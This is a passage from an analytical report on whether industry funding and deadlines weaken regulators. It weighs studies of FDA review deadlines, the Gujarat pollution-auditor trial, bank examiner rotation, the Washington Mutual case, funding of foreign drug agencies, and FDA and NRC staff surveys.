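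If rushing harms the label more than the decision to approve, then a later boxed warning means that the FDA should have approved the drug on the same day with the warning included, rather than kept it off the market. That problem is much easier to fix than a lax standard for approval.

The result is harder to interpret because the comparison group combines drugs that the FDA approved well before the deadline, some of which were presumably easy cases, with drugs it approved later, some after sending the company back for more data. Drugs with difficult applications that took reviewers until the deadline might have had more safety problems than either kind even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to limit this problem by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones, and by comparing them with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992. The estimates varied, but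 none of these checks showed significantly fewer safety problems among near-deadline drugs.

The FDA also now counts review time from the filing date instead of the arrival date, so reviewers working to a 10-month goal have about two months more than those in this study did. The effect may therefore be smaller today.

### The FDA's rebuttal

FDA staff also rejected the 2012 result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli write that the dataset contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, or other differences between drugs that could produce the same pattern. When they used a corrected dataset and added such variables, they found the link between time constraints and later safety events "neither robust nor statistically significant."

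The three were defending their own agency's decisions, but that doesn't rebut their specific charge that the data were bad. Their result makes the large odds ratios much less convincing. It doesn't show that deadlines are harmless, because an analysis of a few hundred drugs can easily miss a moderate effect on events this uncommon.

In a broader study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found that the easily quantified features of a review generally had no association with later safety events. They suggested that reviewers might not have been able to avoid these events with the data they had. This offers some reassurance about the measurable parts of a review, but the quality of a last-minute discussion about a label is not easy to quantify, and Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs there.

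In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, a separate team, Downing and colleagues (2017), followed all 222 new drugs and biologic products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They also found that safety events were more frequent among products approved close to the deadline. But events were less than half as frequent among products reviewed in under 200 days as among those with longer reviews (rate ratio 0.46).

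Those two findings are consistent if the quickest approvals were mostly easy cases and the deadline put the most pressure on difficult ones. They are hard to reconcile with the view that speed itself is the danger. The study is only partly a new test, because its first seven years overlap with the period that Carpenter and colleagues covered. Still, a different team obtained a similar result with a broader measure of harm, so the case for some deadline effect does not depend entirely on the disputed dataset, although the case for a large effect on withdrawals does.

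### Shorter reviews and reported harm

Other researchers have asked whether shorter reviews lead to more harm, regardless of how close to the deadline a drug is approved. In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) counted the serious adverse reactions reported for drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped fund the study, summarized its results in *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. The 310 drugs had 96,751 serious reactions reported within two years of approval, an average of 312 each. Of these reactions, 57,511 involved hospitalization and 17,797 involved a death.

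Olson found that a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths, after adjusting for how widely patients used each drug, their age, sex and health, and how novel the drug was. The average review fell from 31 months in 1990–1992 to under 17 months in 1996–2001. If the relationship held over the full 14-month drop, it would imply about 17 percent more serious reactions for an average drug, or roughly 50 more.

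Olson thought any such risk had to be weighed against the benefits of earlier access. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) attempted this in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. They estimated that faster access had saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank and colleagues (2014) used stronger evidence of danger than individual reports. They counted boxed warnings and safety withdrawals among drugs with new molecules that the FDA approved from 1975 to 2009. There were 748 such drugs, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. Of these, 114 received a boxed warning and 32 left the market for safety reasons.

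With up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the fee law had one of these problems, against 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. In odds, that is

(26.7 / 73.3) / (21.2 / 78.8) = 1.35.

The difference was statistically significant. Antidepressants and a common group of painkillers accounted for 30 percent of the label changes, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those two classes. Excluding them, the rate after the fee law was 27.4 per 100, according to Healio's *Black-box warnings, market withdrawals increased after PDUFA enactment* (2014), so they had not inflated it.

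The lead author, Cassie Frank, said in Public Citizen's *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014) that the FDA, in its hurry, was "apparently failing to distinguish useful drugs from toxic ones." In the article itself, the researchers were more careful and wrote that they could not establish causality. The study compared two eras, so anything else that changed after 1992 could have produced the difference.

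Newer research gives little sign that the problem grew. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues studied 560 drugs approved before and after the 2007 law that renewed the fees and strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken a safety action on 20.7 percent of the earlier drugs and 14.4 percent of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Short reviews did not appear especially dangerous. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, drugs whose reviews had lasted more than 400 days tended to have safety actions sooner. A long review may be a sign that the FDA was already worried about the drug.

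### Why the studies disagree

Drugs that the FDA reviews quickly tend to be for sicker people. Someone with advanced cancer may go to the hospital or die whatever medicine they take, and their doctor may still report the newest drug as a suspected cause. In Olson's data, drugs for AIDS and cancer had more reported reactions than most, as did novel drugs generally. In the study by Doernberg and colleagues, drugs in the FDA's fast-track and breakthrough programs, which are for serious conditions, had earlier safety actions. Researchers can adjust for the disease, but two patients with the same diagnosis may differ greatly in how ill they are.

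A study's results also depend on which safety outcomes it counts. *Accelerated approval* lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on early signs of benefit. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69 percent) had a later safety action. That count includes ordinary additions to a label's warnings, so it is not directly comparable to the 32 percent of products with safety events that Downing and colleagues found. Only 6 of the cancer drugs got a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

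Detection of adverse reactions has probably changed too. Lexchin's *How safe are new drugs?* shows that Canadian authorities received 4,663 reports of adverse reactions in 1998 and 41,923 in 2011. Prescriptions only doubled, so reports rose from about 18 to 80 per million prescriptions. Drugs can't have become four times as dangerous in 13 years without anyone noticing, so much of the increase probably came from better detection or more willingness to report. The share of new drugs that companies eventually withdrew in Canada, 4.2 percent overall, did not change between 1990 and 2009.

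The steady withdrawal rate may mean that the quality of new drugs stayed the same. But as Lexchin points out, regulators may instead have become better at spotting dangers while the review before approval became less strict, in which case the rate would be a poor guide to safety. Better detection is also an alternative explanation for the results of the study by Frank and colleagues. A drug approved in 1980 was 16 years old in 1996, while one approved in 1995 reached that age in 2011, when the FDA had better data and more power to demand a label change.

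Where a drug is first launched also affects the numbers. When American approvals lagged behind foreign ones, a drug's dangers were sometimes discovered in European patients before Americans could take it. Faster reviews have made the United States the first market more often, so more of these dangers are now discovered in American patients. Olson found more serious reactions among drugs that reached the United States soon after their first launch elsewhere. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, also included the gap between launches in their analysis.

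Adjusting for that gap makes sense for judging how well FDA reviewers assess the evidence they have, but less sense for measuring the whole effect of faster review. One effect of faster review is that American patients lose the benefit of foreign experience with a drug, and the adjustment removes part of that effect from the estimate.

The hardest obstacle for these studies is that few drugs are withdrawn. Downing and colleagues followed 222 products for a median of nearly 12 years and recorded 123 safety events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals (HealthDay, *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, 2017).

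Suppose half of the 222 products were approved near the deadline, and two of the three withdrawals came from that half. The withdrawal rate would look twice as high for near-deadline approvals. Correcting one withdrawn drug's approval date could change the split from 2–1 to 3–0, or to 1–2, and a 1–2 split would make near-deadline drugs look safer than the rest. Even a 3–0 split would be weak evidence, because if each withdrawal were equally likely to fall in either half, all three would fall in the same half one time in four. With so few withdrawals, a few disputed data errors can determine whether a study finds a difference.

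Carpenter and colleagues estimated that each safety withdrawal was associated with almost 30,000 additional reports of adverse events linked to a death. They call such figures only suggestive, because each report records a suspected link and many events go unreported. They also don't attribute those deaths to the deadlines. But if the true number is even a small fraction of that, one extra withdrawal every few years would mean serious harm that no statistical test on 222 products could detect.

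### Would tax funding remove the problem?

The 2012 study compares drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at other times, but all of them went through the same fee-supported review program. So even if Carpenter and colleagues are right on every disputed point, their result is evidence about deadlines and can't show whether reviewers are more lenient because companies pay them.

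After adjusting for review speed, Olson found little association between the fee program and adverse reactions. Any risk the program added seems to have come mainly from faster reviews, and Congress could have set the same 10-month goal for a tax-funded FDA.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush to approve drugs where no formal deadline could explain it. They studied thousands of drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.

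In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. Three economists who studied this pattern think that regulators try to finish pending reviews before the year-end break. The agencies have different formal review targets, and the FDA's budget year ends in September, so neither gives regulators a reason to rush in December.

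They also tested whether regulators had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year, and found that the December drugs were no more novel than others. They tested whether companies had timed risky applications to fall due in December, and found that American drugs with a December deadline had no more reported problems than the rest. The extra problems appeared only among drugs that the FDA approved in December.

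Their estimate of the death toll is much less secure. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved 77 drugs in an average December, and drugs from other months had about 1,200 reported adverse effects each. The low estimate is

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400 deaths a year,

where 0.076 is the share of American reports that involved a death. This assumes that hurry caused all of the extra reports and that the drugs caused all of the reported deaths. Other assumptions take the figure as high as 9,000. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review might benefit patients overall.

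The December pattern suggests that regulators will hurry even when there is no penalty for lateness, so the problem can arise without industry money, though that money might make it worse. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the FDA worked to meet its deadlines because a poor record could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. A tax-funded agency with the same deadline might have felt freer to miss it, though a legislature can also punish slowness with a budget cut. Cohen and colleagues did not compare agencies by how they were funded, so their study can't show whether industry fees make the problem worse.

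Some of the critics also look beyond the payments. Wolfe, who worked on the 2014 study, reported seeing no evidence of corruption, according to Healio, but complained that Congress gives companies easier routes to approval in return for their money. In Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), Wolfe also attributes the effect partly to changes in law and attitude that came with the fees.

Even a proven loss of safety would not be capture unless the industry had intended it. Companies plainly wanted faster decisions, but it is less clear that they wanted worse ones. Carpenter and colleagues note that a safety scandal can reduce a manufacturer's sales and damage public trust in it, and that patient groups who had campaigned for faster access may have suffered some of the harm.

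Changing the deadlines could reduce the rush without changing who funds the regulator. Earlier research on deadlines suggests grace periods, which would make it matter less whether a review finishes a day early or a day late. For the December surge, Cohen and colleagues propose limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11, or holding year-end approvals for one more check in January. A monthly limit would make some patients wait for good drugs only because the limit had been reached. The January check would delay them less, but it would need reviewers with time to spare.

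## An experiment and comparisons in which the payer differs

Nobody can rerun the FDA's or the NRC's decisions with different funding. In some other kinds of oversight, people do the same job under different financial arrangements, and comparing them comes closer to a test. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

### Factories that hire their own auditors

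The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. Most of these plants hire and pay a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the plant and the board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable.

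The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams need a new certificate from the board every two years, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor. Among plants that disclosed what they paid, the average price of an audit was 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

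The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

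Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two sets of readings, using figures calculated from the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
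| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Under the old one, auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particles in chimney smoke, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were above the limit. Auditors still invented some readings under the new system, when 39 percent of their particle readings fell in the range, compared with 14 percent of the colleges'.

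FDA approvals also bunch just before a deadline, but researchers can judge those decisions only by what happens to patients years later. In Gujarat, researchers had a second measurement of the same chimney, taken days after the first, so they could tell directly which reports were wrong.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system. The improvement therefore didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

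### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

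The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. Nearly all the cuts prompted by honest reports came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board punished extreme violations most harshly. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its power disconnected in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in less than 10 percent of cases when the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

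A few extremely high readings at old-system plants account for part of the reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11, though they had good reason to think those readings were genuine. They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked?

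The trial tested the changes as a package because there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks alone would be weak if auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

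Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start, before accuracy affected their pay. When the accuracy bonus began, their readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random.

There is also tentative evidence that re-checks worked on their own. Audit firms became more accurate at old-system plants after the colleges re-checked one of their clients there. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the threat of getting caught seems to have made the auditors more honest.

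The trial provides even less evidence about whether the source of the money matters. The pool held funds raised for the study, so the trial did not test what would happen if the plants had to fund the pool themselves. An auditor paid from such a pool would still have no reason to please any one plant, and the results might well be similar. But the plants would have a shared interest in keeping the auditors' pay low or the re-checks few, and could lobby for both. The same uncertainty applies to proposals to pay AI developers' auditors from central pools.

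Drug user fees resemble the new system more than the old one. A drug company can't pick its FDA reviewers, it pays a fee set in advance by a formula, and the FDA pools the money. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence against letting companies hire their own inspectors but weak evidence against drug user fees. The FDA does lack one important part of the reform, because no outside body routinely repeats a random sample of its reviews.

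### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

American banks can choose their regulator, within limits, by getting a charter, or license, from either the federal government or a state. A state agency and a federal agency together supervise each state-chartered bank. The federal agency is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. The states fund their supervision with fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the two federal agencies don't charge these banks for examinations.

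*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies banks that state and federal examiners visit in turn. This avoids the bias in a simple comparison of strict and lenient regulators, since risky banks may seek out the lenient ones. Under rules from the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners alternate every 12 or 18 months at most healthy state-chartered banks. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so neither examiner should regularly find banks in worse condition than the other does.

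Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners systematically gave the same bank worse ratings than state examiners did. If both had applied the same standard, each would have made about half of the downgrades and half of the upgrades. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades but only 45 percent of the upgrades. They also made 69 percent of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgment.

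Several results suggest that the state examiners were too lenient, rather than the federal examiners too harsh. The gap between their ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. Banks that federal examiners had rated more harshly than state examiners had were more likely to fall into severe distress later, and a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood. Banks also reported more capital and more bad loans during federal turns, while their lending grew at the same pace. These are associations, as the researchers acknowledge, and some bank failures are an unavoidable result of useful risk-taking.

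### Fees, jobs or skill?

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why some state examiners were more lenient than others. The table shows the approximate effect of a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

| Factor | Increase in the gap between state and federal ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | 50% |
| Larger bank | 30% |
| Fewer state examiners who later get jobs in finance | 25% |
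| Slower growth in local house prices | 20% |
| Less spending on training examiners | 10% |

Unemployment had the largest effect. State officials seem to be more lenient with banks when strictness might reduce local jobs or lending, which is also when weak banks need the closest attention. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this leniency would be capture only if the banks had brought it about. A state agency funded by taxes might do the same.

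Large banks pay higher fees, so the effect of bank size could be a sign that fees matter. But large banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can switch charters more easily, since switching costs about the same for a bank of any size. Any of these differences could explain the 30 percent. A direct test would need data on what each bank paid, which the researchers did not have. Kisin and Manela's *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) is also about the funding of bank regulators. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* still listed it as a working paper in 2017.

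Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners in the most lenient states moved into finance less often, the opposite of what would be expected if examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. They took the moves as a sign of skill. Their earlier draft (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) named regulatory capture as a partial explanation for the differences among states, but the 2013 version reports no support for corruption as a cause.

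State agencies were stricter if they spent more of their budget on training and had more experienced examiners, but they were no stricter if they had bigger budgets relative to the assets they supervised, or more examiners per bank. Money for a regulator may therefore add little useful capacity if it only adds people, which is a reason for caution about the staff counts that defenders of drug fees cite.

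### The thrift regulator and its largest payer

The banks in the rotation were fairly small, and they were healthy when they entered it. Washington Mutual (WaMu) had more than $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees when it collapsed in September 2008, and its collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. It was a thrift, a bank that specializes in home loans. Its main regulator was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency that Congress has since abolished.

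The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised. A Senate staff inquiry found that WaMu's fees made up 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget, more than any other bank's, according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. Senator Carl Levin, who led the inquiry, called this a "clear conflict of interest."

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) contains the full findings of Levin's subcommittee staff. From 2004 to 2008, the OTS repeatedly found serious problems in WaMu's lending, appraisals and risk management, and asked the bank to correct them, which WaMu promised to do but didn't. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars, and it sometimes obstructed the FDIC's attempts to examine WaMu. The two agencies' inspectors general made similar criticisms in a joint report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little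 to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

OTS examiners had identified the danger years before the collapse. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describes them as frustrated and demoralized, and their supervisors as reluctant to act on their findings. If fees influenced the agency, they did so when managers decided whether to confront the bank.

WaMu could also have switched regulators by changing its charter. If the OTS depended entirely on fees, losing WaMu would have forced it to shrink or to raise other thrifts' fees by 14 to 18 percent, giving them a reason to leave too. A company with many nuclear reactors may pay the NRC a similar share, but it can't switch to another regulator.

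Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had already shown that the threat was real by becoming a thrift under the OTS in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, write that it moved because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, was examining its property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. The OCC also gets nearly all its money from the banks it supervises, according to American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it OCC has inherent conflict of interest*. So one fee-funded agency was strict enough to lose a large payer to another.

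Showing that WaMu's fees caused the leniency is harder. If they did, the OTS should have been tougher on thrifts that paid it little. But the Senate staff concluded that the agency treated the banks it oversaw in general as "constituents," and The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the finding as capture of the whole agency. A general fear of losing thrifts to other regulators would fit that pattern better than special deference to one large payer. A sincere belief that lenders could correct their own mistakes would also fit better, and that belief, which many people held during the housing boom, has nothing to do with fees.

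### Six drug agencies compared

Drug regulators in different countries also depend on industry funding to different degrees. For *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal BMJ, Demasi (2022) asked six leading agencies about their funding and decisions. Most of the figures are from 2020 to 2022. For the United States and Canada, the share that comes from fees is a share of the human drugs budget only.

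| Agency | Share of budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by a faster route, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% |
| United States (FDA) | 65% | 69% (drugs), 29% (biologics) | 68% |
| Japan | 85% | not disclosed | 26% |
| Britain | 86% | 98.5% | 36% |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% |

The five agencies provide only weak evidence that regulators more reliant on industry fees approve more applications. The three with the highest fee shares approved at least 88 percent of applications, and Canada and the United States approved a smaller percentage, but chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in six. The use of faster routes has almost no relationship to fee share. Australia has the highest fee share and seldom used these routes, while the FDA, with the second-lowest, used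 them for two-thirds of its new drugs.

The approval rate is a poor measure of leniency, so a longer list of countries wouldn't solve the problem. The rate depends on which drugs companies submit and on whether they withdraw weak applications before a decision. A company may apply in a smaller market only after a larger one has approved the drug, which would raise the smaller country's approval rate however strict its reviewers are. The FDA's rate may look low partly because its refusals are often temporary. Most importantly, a high approval rate would be a fault only if the agency was approving drugs it should have rejected, and the table has no data on that.

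Governments also don't choose funding at random. Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) found in *Who Pays for Banking Supervision* that public funding is more common where the central bank supervises banks, and fees are more common where a separate agency does. Comparing fee-funded with publicly funded bank supervisors therefore also largely means comparing separate agencies with central banks. Drug agencies may differ in similar ways. Following one agency over time would avoid some of this problem. Fees supplied 20 percent of the European Medicines Agency's budget in 1995, 75 percent in 2010 and 89 percent by 2022, but drug science and European law also changed over those years.

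Other measures of rigor don't correspond to the fee share either. Only the American and Japanese agencies routinely obtain trial data on individual patients, while most of the others rely on companies' summaries. Canada's agency doesn't routinely obtain patient-level data, though it takes the smallest share from industry.

Demasi also quotes critics who object to fee funding itself. The sociologist Donald Light calls Australia's system "a prime example of institutional corruption." Australia's agency denies any conflict of interest and points out that legislation fixes its charges. The sociologist Courtney Davis suggests funding regulators through general taxation or a levy on drug companies. Davis considers the American system the worst kind because the industry helps renegotiate its terms and the FDA's goals. Companies would still pay under a levy, so Davis's main complaint is about their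 role in setting the terms. By that standard, an agency could depend less on fees than most of its foreign counterparts and still be the most exposed to its industry.

### Choosing, leaving and paying

Among the features that vary in these cases, the evidence of harm is strongest for letting a company choose its overseer. Gujarat's auditors falsified more than a quarter of their readings when plants could hire them, and very few when plants could not. The new system also brought re-checks and better pay, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to ending the plants' choice of auditor. But the old system already had certification, limits on repeat business and penalties for false reports, and these rules didn't prevent the falsification while plants controlled hiring.

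The power to leave an auditor or regulator is much like the power to choose one, but it is exercised later. A plant that disliked its auditor could hire another the next year, and a thrift that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its charter. The evidence on leaving is weaker, because it consists mainly of two lenders in one housing boom and a bank-size effect with several possible explanations.

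None of these studies isolates the effect of industry money on a regulator that companies can neither choose nor leave. The FDIC is the closest case. American Banker notes that it collects deposit insurance premiums from all American banks, whichever agency supervises them, so a bank can't avoid the premiums by changing its regulator. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, gets most of its revenue from the loans and securities it owns. Both were stricter than the state examiners they shared banks with. The FDIC made 60 percent of the downgrades at its shared banks, and the Federal Reserve made 73 percent at its shared banks. The comparison is limited because the FDIC pays when a bank fails, which gives it a special reason to be strict, and because the two agencies examine different banks. Still, the FDIC's record shows that a regulator funded by an industry can be stricter with it than other officials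 are.

An independent second check also seems to help, whoever pays for the first. Re-checks made auditors more honest even when the plants had hired them. Agarwal and colleagues studied banks whose state and federal examiners began to take turns instead of both supervising all the time. These banks got better ratings and held slightly less capital than similar banks without the change, which suggests that the stricter examiner's constant presence had kept standards up.

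## Staff surveys and inquiries into single decisions

Staff surveys and inquiries can provide evidence of what officials were thinking, which can't be learned from a surge of approvals before a deadline or a gap between two examiners' ratings. Employees can describe pressure that such data don't capture, and investigators can read internal memos and question the people who made a decision. But survey respondents may not be typical of their colleagues, and investigators mostly study decisions that turned out badly.

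### FDA reviewers on time and pressure

In 2002 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, surveyed the staff who review new drugs. The director of the FDA's drugs center had asked for the inquiry. Of the roughly 846 reviewers and managers who could fill in the anonymous online form, 401 (47 percent) did. The table gives the main results from *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2003).

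| Answer | Share of FDA respondents |
|---|---|
| Confident in the FDA's decisions on whether a drug works | 78% |
| Confident in its decisions on whether a drug is safe | 64% |
| Six months is too short for a priority review | 58% |
| Ten months is too short for a standard review | 25% |
| In-depth review has become harder (staff with at least five years' service) | 40% |
| The FDA allows little or no room for differing scientific opinions | 21% |

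The respondents who thought in-depth review had become harder mainly blamed a lack of time. In interviews, however, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the deadlines. The inspector general had not looked for evidence of a danger to public health and had none.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that deadlines do most harm to a drug's label and to outside consultation, and some of the office's other findings fit that suspicion. For the 15 new-molecule drugs the center approved in fiscal year 2001, 27 percent of the changes to proposed labels came in the last 14 days of the review. Advisory committees considered 12 of 30 new-molecule drugs in 1998, but only 5 of 24 in 2001. FDA managers said they had little time to hold the committee meetings.

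The inspector general saw the deadlines as part of the problem and suggested that the FDA consider allowing an extra month or two for standard reviews and for those that involve a committee. The office also expected the 2002 fee renewal to ease the workload by paying for almost 300 more staff.

Two years later, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that supports government whistleblowers, obtained the answers to individual questions through a freedom of information request. According to PEER's *FDA Scientist Survey Summary*, 18 percent of respondents said they had been pressured to approve a drug or recommend its approval "despite reservations about the safety, efficacy or quality of the drug." The inspector general's executive summary had left this result out. Two-thirds of respondents lacked confidence in the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale.

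The inspector general counted 64 percent of respondents as confident in the FDA's safety decisions, while PEER, citing the same answers, stressed the other 36 percent, who were only somewhat confident or not confident. Only 13 percent were completely confident. In *Survey*, an FDA spokesman told Fox News that the results confirmed reviewers' belief that the agency assesses drugs properly.

The question about pressure didn't cover who had applied it or why. A reviewer could have given the same answer whether the supervisor was worried about a deadline, wanted to please a company or thought the reviewer was wrong.

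### A broader survey of FDA scientists

In 2006 the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) and PEER mailed a questionnaire to 5,918 scientists throughout the FDA, and 997 of them, or 17 percent, replied. Respondents worked on food, devices and veterinary medicine as well as drugs. The full results are in the *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006).

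One question was how often respondents had been asked, for nonscientific reasons, to "inappropriately exclude or alter technical information" or their conclusions in an FDA document. Ten people answered "frequently," 59 "occasionally" and 76 "seldom." The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Scientists Report Their Safety Concerns in Poll* gave these 145 people as 15 percent of everyone who answered. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006) reported 18 percent in its own summary because it left out 178 people who had chosen "not applicable."

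Respondents also said whether they knew of cases in which outsiders had improperly interfered with FDA decisions. The percentages for these answers also exclude "not applicable" responses.

| Source of interference | Respondents who knew of at least a few cases |
|---|---|
| Political appointees at the FDA or HHS | 61% |
| Commercial interests | 60% |
| Members of Congress | 54% |
| Advocacy groups and other non-governmental interests | 50% |

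Commercial interests don't stand out in the survey responses, even though the item about them also covered failed attempts to change a decision. They might be expected to stand out if dependence on fees gave companies unusual influence over the agency. But politicians may act on a company's behalf, and many respondents may have had the same few well-known cases in mind.

Sixty-five percent of respondents rated the FDA's service to industry at 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 54 percent for its service to consumers and the public. About 70 percent disagreed that the agency had enough resources for its mission, and complaints about capacity were far more common than reports of altered science.

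The questionnaire had no item on user fees. An FDA spokeswoman called the survey "highly unscientific, with a number of leading questions and innuendo," according to a news story that GMWatch reposted as *Scientists at FDA tell of outside pressures* (2006). The criticism is partly justified, because several items used words such as "inappropriately," which respondents had to interpret for themselves, and the form identified its sponsors as campaigning organizations.

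In 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012) sent a similar questionnaire to 7,043 FDA scientists and found progress, though hundreds still worried about political or business influence. According to GBH's *FDA Scientists Feel a Little Better About Where They Work* (2012), 652 respondents thought the agency was moving in the right direction, up from 309 in 2006. Fees paid for a growing share of drug review over those years, so greater dependence on industry money did not prevent morale from recovering. But the two surveys may have reached different people, and the agency's leadership had changed.

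The National Academies committee asked FDA staff more directly about fees for its 2006 report on drug safety. Some said the source of their salary made no difference to their daily work. Others worried about the workload and knew the agency would have to cut jobs if a displeased industry worked to end the fees and Congress didn't replace the money. Managers tended to describe the review deadlines as goals that any responsible agency should set. The committee didn't count how many staff held each view, but the second group's answers show that at least some had the fear that the theory of renewal pressure depends on.

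### NRC staff

The NRC's inspector general has commissioned surveys of the agency's entire staff since 1998. For the inspector general's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), the consulting firm Willis Towers Watson invited 2,802 employees to take part in February 2020, and 2,132 (76 percent) did.

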